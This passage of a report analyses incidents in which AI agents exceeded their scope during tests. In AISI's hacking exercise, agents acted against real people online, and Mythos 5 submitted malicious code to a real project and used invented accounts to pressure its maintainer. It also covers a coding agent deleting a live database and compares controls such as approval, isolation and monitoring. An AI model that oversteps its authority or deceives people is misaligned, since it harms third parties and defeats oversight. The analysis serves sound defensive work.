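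The company promises more continuous monitoring of its tests and stricter checks on its vendors. It also thinks the models would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly said which systems were in scope. A better prompt would be an easy improvement, but PocketOS's agent exceeded its authority despite having written rules. A prompt can also misdescribe the barriers meant to back it up, as the prompts in these tests did.

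### The UK institute's 122 runs

In late July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. Each agent had to complete a challenge inside a simulated network, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* says that the institute gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and deliberately disabled the model developers' cyber classifiers. It did not tell the agents to avoid deceiving people or to use the internet only for downloads.

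In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. This implies that such actions occurred in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) and one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 (3%).

The worst of these actions began when an agent opened a pull request containing malicious code on a real open-source project. The agent then invented several people and used their accounts to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. A member of the public became suspicious of the code and examined it in an isolated environment. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted, but says that in several cases the outcome depended on human vigilance rather than a reliable technical barrier.

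The institute's agents had therefore given review work to a maintainer who was not part of the test and didn't know about it. The case is also one of the clearest examples of a human reviewer stopping a harmful change, though one refusal doesn't show how often other maintainers would have noticed the problem.

The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July and went unnoticed for up to three days. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff began examining the agent's work within minutes and ended all the runs within an hour.

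AISI is adding narrower network controls and monitoring that can flag or block actions during a test. It will also check more carefully that agents can solve each task in the intended way. Some prompts had wrongly suggested that no legitimate solution existed. These prompts don't explain every incident, because agents also exceeded their scope in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

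### Which controls might have helped

The answers in the next table are inferences from the published accounts. Nobody has rerun the incidents with each control added separately.

| Control | PocketOS | Hugging Face | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Perhaps, if the request had named the live database | Impractical on that scale | Doubtful for most actions | Probably, for messages to real people |
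| Narrower credential | Probably, if it had ruled out deletion | Only partly | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Network isolation | Perhaps | Probably, if agents had shared no server | Almost certainly | Probably |
| Faster monitoring | No | Probably, if staff had stopped the tests | Probably, in the longer runs | Probably |

At PocketOS, the deletion request identified the storage volume only by a code, with no indication that it held live data. A developer who thought the agent was working in staging could easily have approved it. In Anthropic's tests, a reviewer would have started with the model's false belief that the targets were simulated, though some behaviour might still have raised suspicion. Mythos 5 spent a long time trying to get a phone number and an email account so it could publish its package, and Anthropic thinks a human participant would probably have realised that the exercise had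 become real.

The Hugging Face attack produced far too much activity for people to approve step by step. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the quickest kind of approval took a median of 16.3 seconds. At that speed, one person would need about 317 hours just to read the agents' 70,000 messages and files.

Narrower credentials matter most in ordinary software work, where the company issues the credentials itself. In the three tests, agents often used credentials that other people had exposed, or accounts they had created, and the testers could not restrict those. OpenAI removed the shared server credential from new research jobs on 5 and 6 July, but the attack began within a week.

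Network isolation would have made the clearest difference in Anthropic's tests, where both partners thought it was already in place. For the accounting company, an automatic check could try to reach the live site and the payment service from the agent's machine, and start the job only if both attempts failed. Once built, the check would take little human time. Isolation wouldn't help when the company wants the agent to test the live site, because the agent needs network access to it. The company would then have to rely on credentials and on limits in the site itself to prevent damaging actions.

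Monitoring works only if people can respond before the harm is done. A 30-minute rule would have been useless at PocketOS, where the deletion took nine seconds. Railway's 48-hour delay gives people time to notice and undo a mistake without having to approve every deletion. Delaying deletions can't recover stolen data, so a security agent that might expose customers' invoices needs a control that blocks the exposure before it happens.

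Monitoring also needs staff. Suppose the accounting company's agents cause 20 severe alerts a week and each takes half an hour to investigate. Somebody has to spend ten hours a week on them, some of it at night if the agents work then. That person also needs the authority to stop a job that another team wants finished. Running agents without step-by-step approval saves developers' time, but on-call work for the security team offsets part of the saving.

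### Why the cases give no failure rate

None of the four cases involved a commercial AppSec agent. PocketOS was using a general coding agent, and the other three cases involved models under test. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm that compared the OpenAI and Anthropic disclosures, says that two in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern". AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

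The published rates vary widely with the test conditions and with what was counted. Anthropic found unauthorised access in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122, or about one in 12. Both sets of tests included Mythos 5, but the tasks and the mix of models differed. AISI gave every agent internet access, while Anthropic reviewed all the runs in which a model could have obtained it. AISI also counted unsuccessful attempts, such as the rejected code, while Anthropic counted only runs in which a model got into a real organisation's systems.

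Dividing the 700 attacking agents by all the agents in OpenAI's test would also be misleading because many joined after reading messages from others, so they were not 700 separate failures. For PocketOS, nobody has published the number of similar tasks that coding agents completed without deleting anything.

Incident reports also leave out incidents that nobody notices or discloses. Anthropic found its three cases only because it searched old records, and a vendor that never searches could truthfully report that it knows of no incidents.

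A commercial product could behave better than the models under test because it has more safeguards. OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that its product's instructions and surrounding software could reduce a model's tendency to compromise outside infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. But an AppSec agent has to carry out attacks to do its job, so its vendor may have to loosen some filters that would stop an ordinary coding agent. The agent may also hold a customer's credentials, which the test agents had to find.

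According to The Decoder, METR thinks investigators should establish, among other things, which safeguards were active during an incident, what caused the behaviour and whether the planned remedy would address that cause. To estimate a failure rate, they would also need records of jobs in which nothing seemed to go wrong. A vendor could define a breach of scope in advance, count all its customers' jobs and have outsiders examine a random sample of the logs. If they examined 1,000 jobs and found no breach, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.3%.
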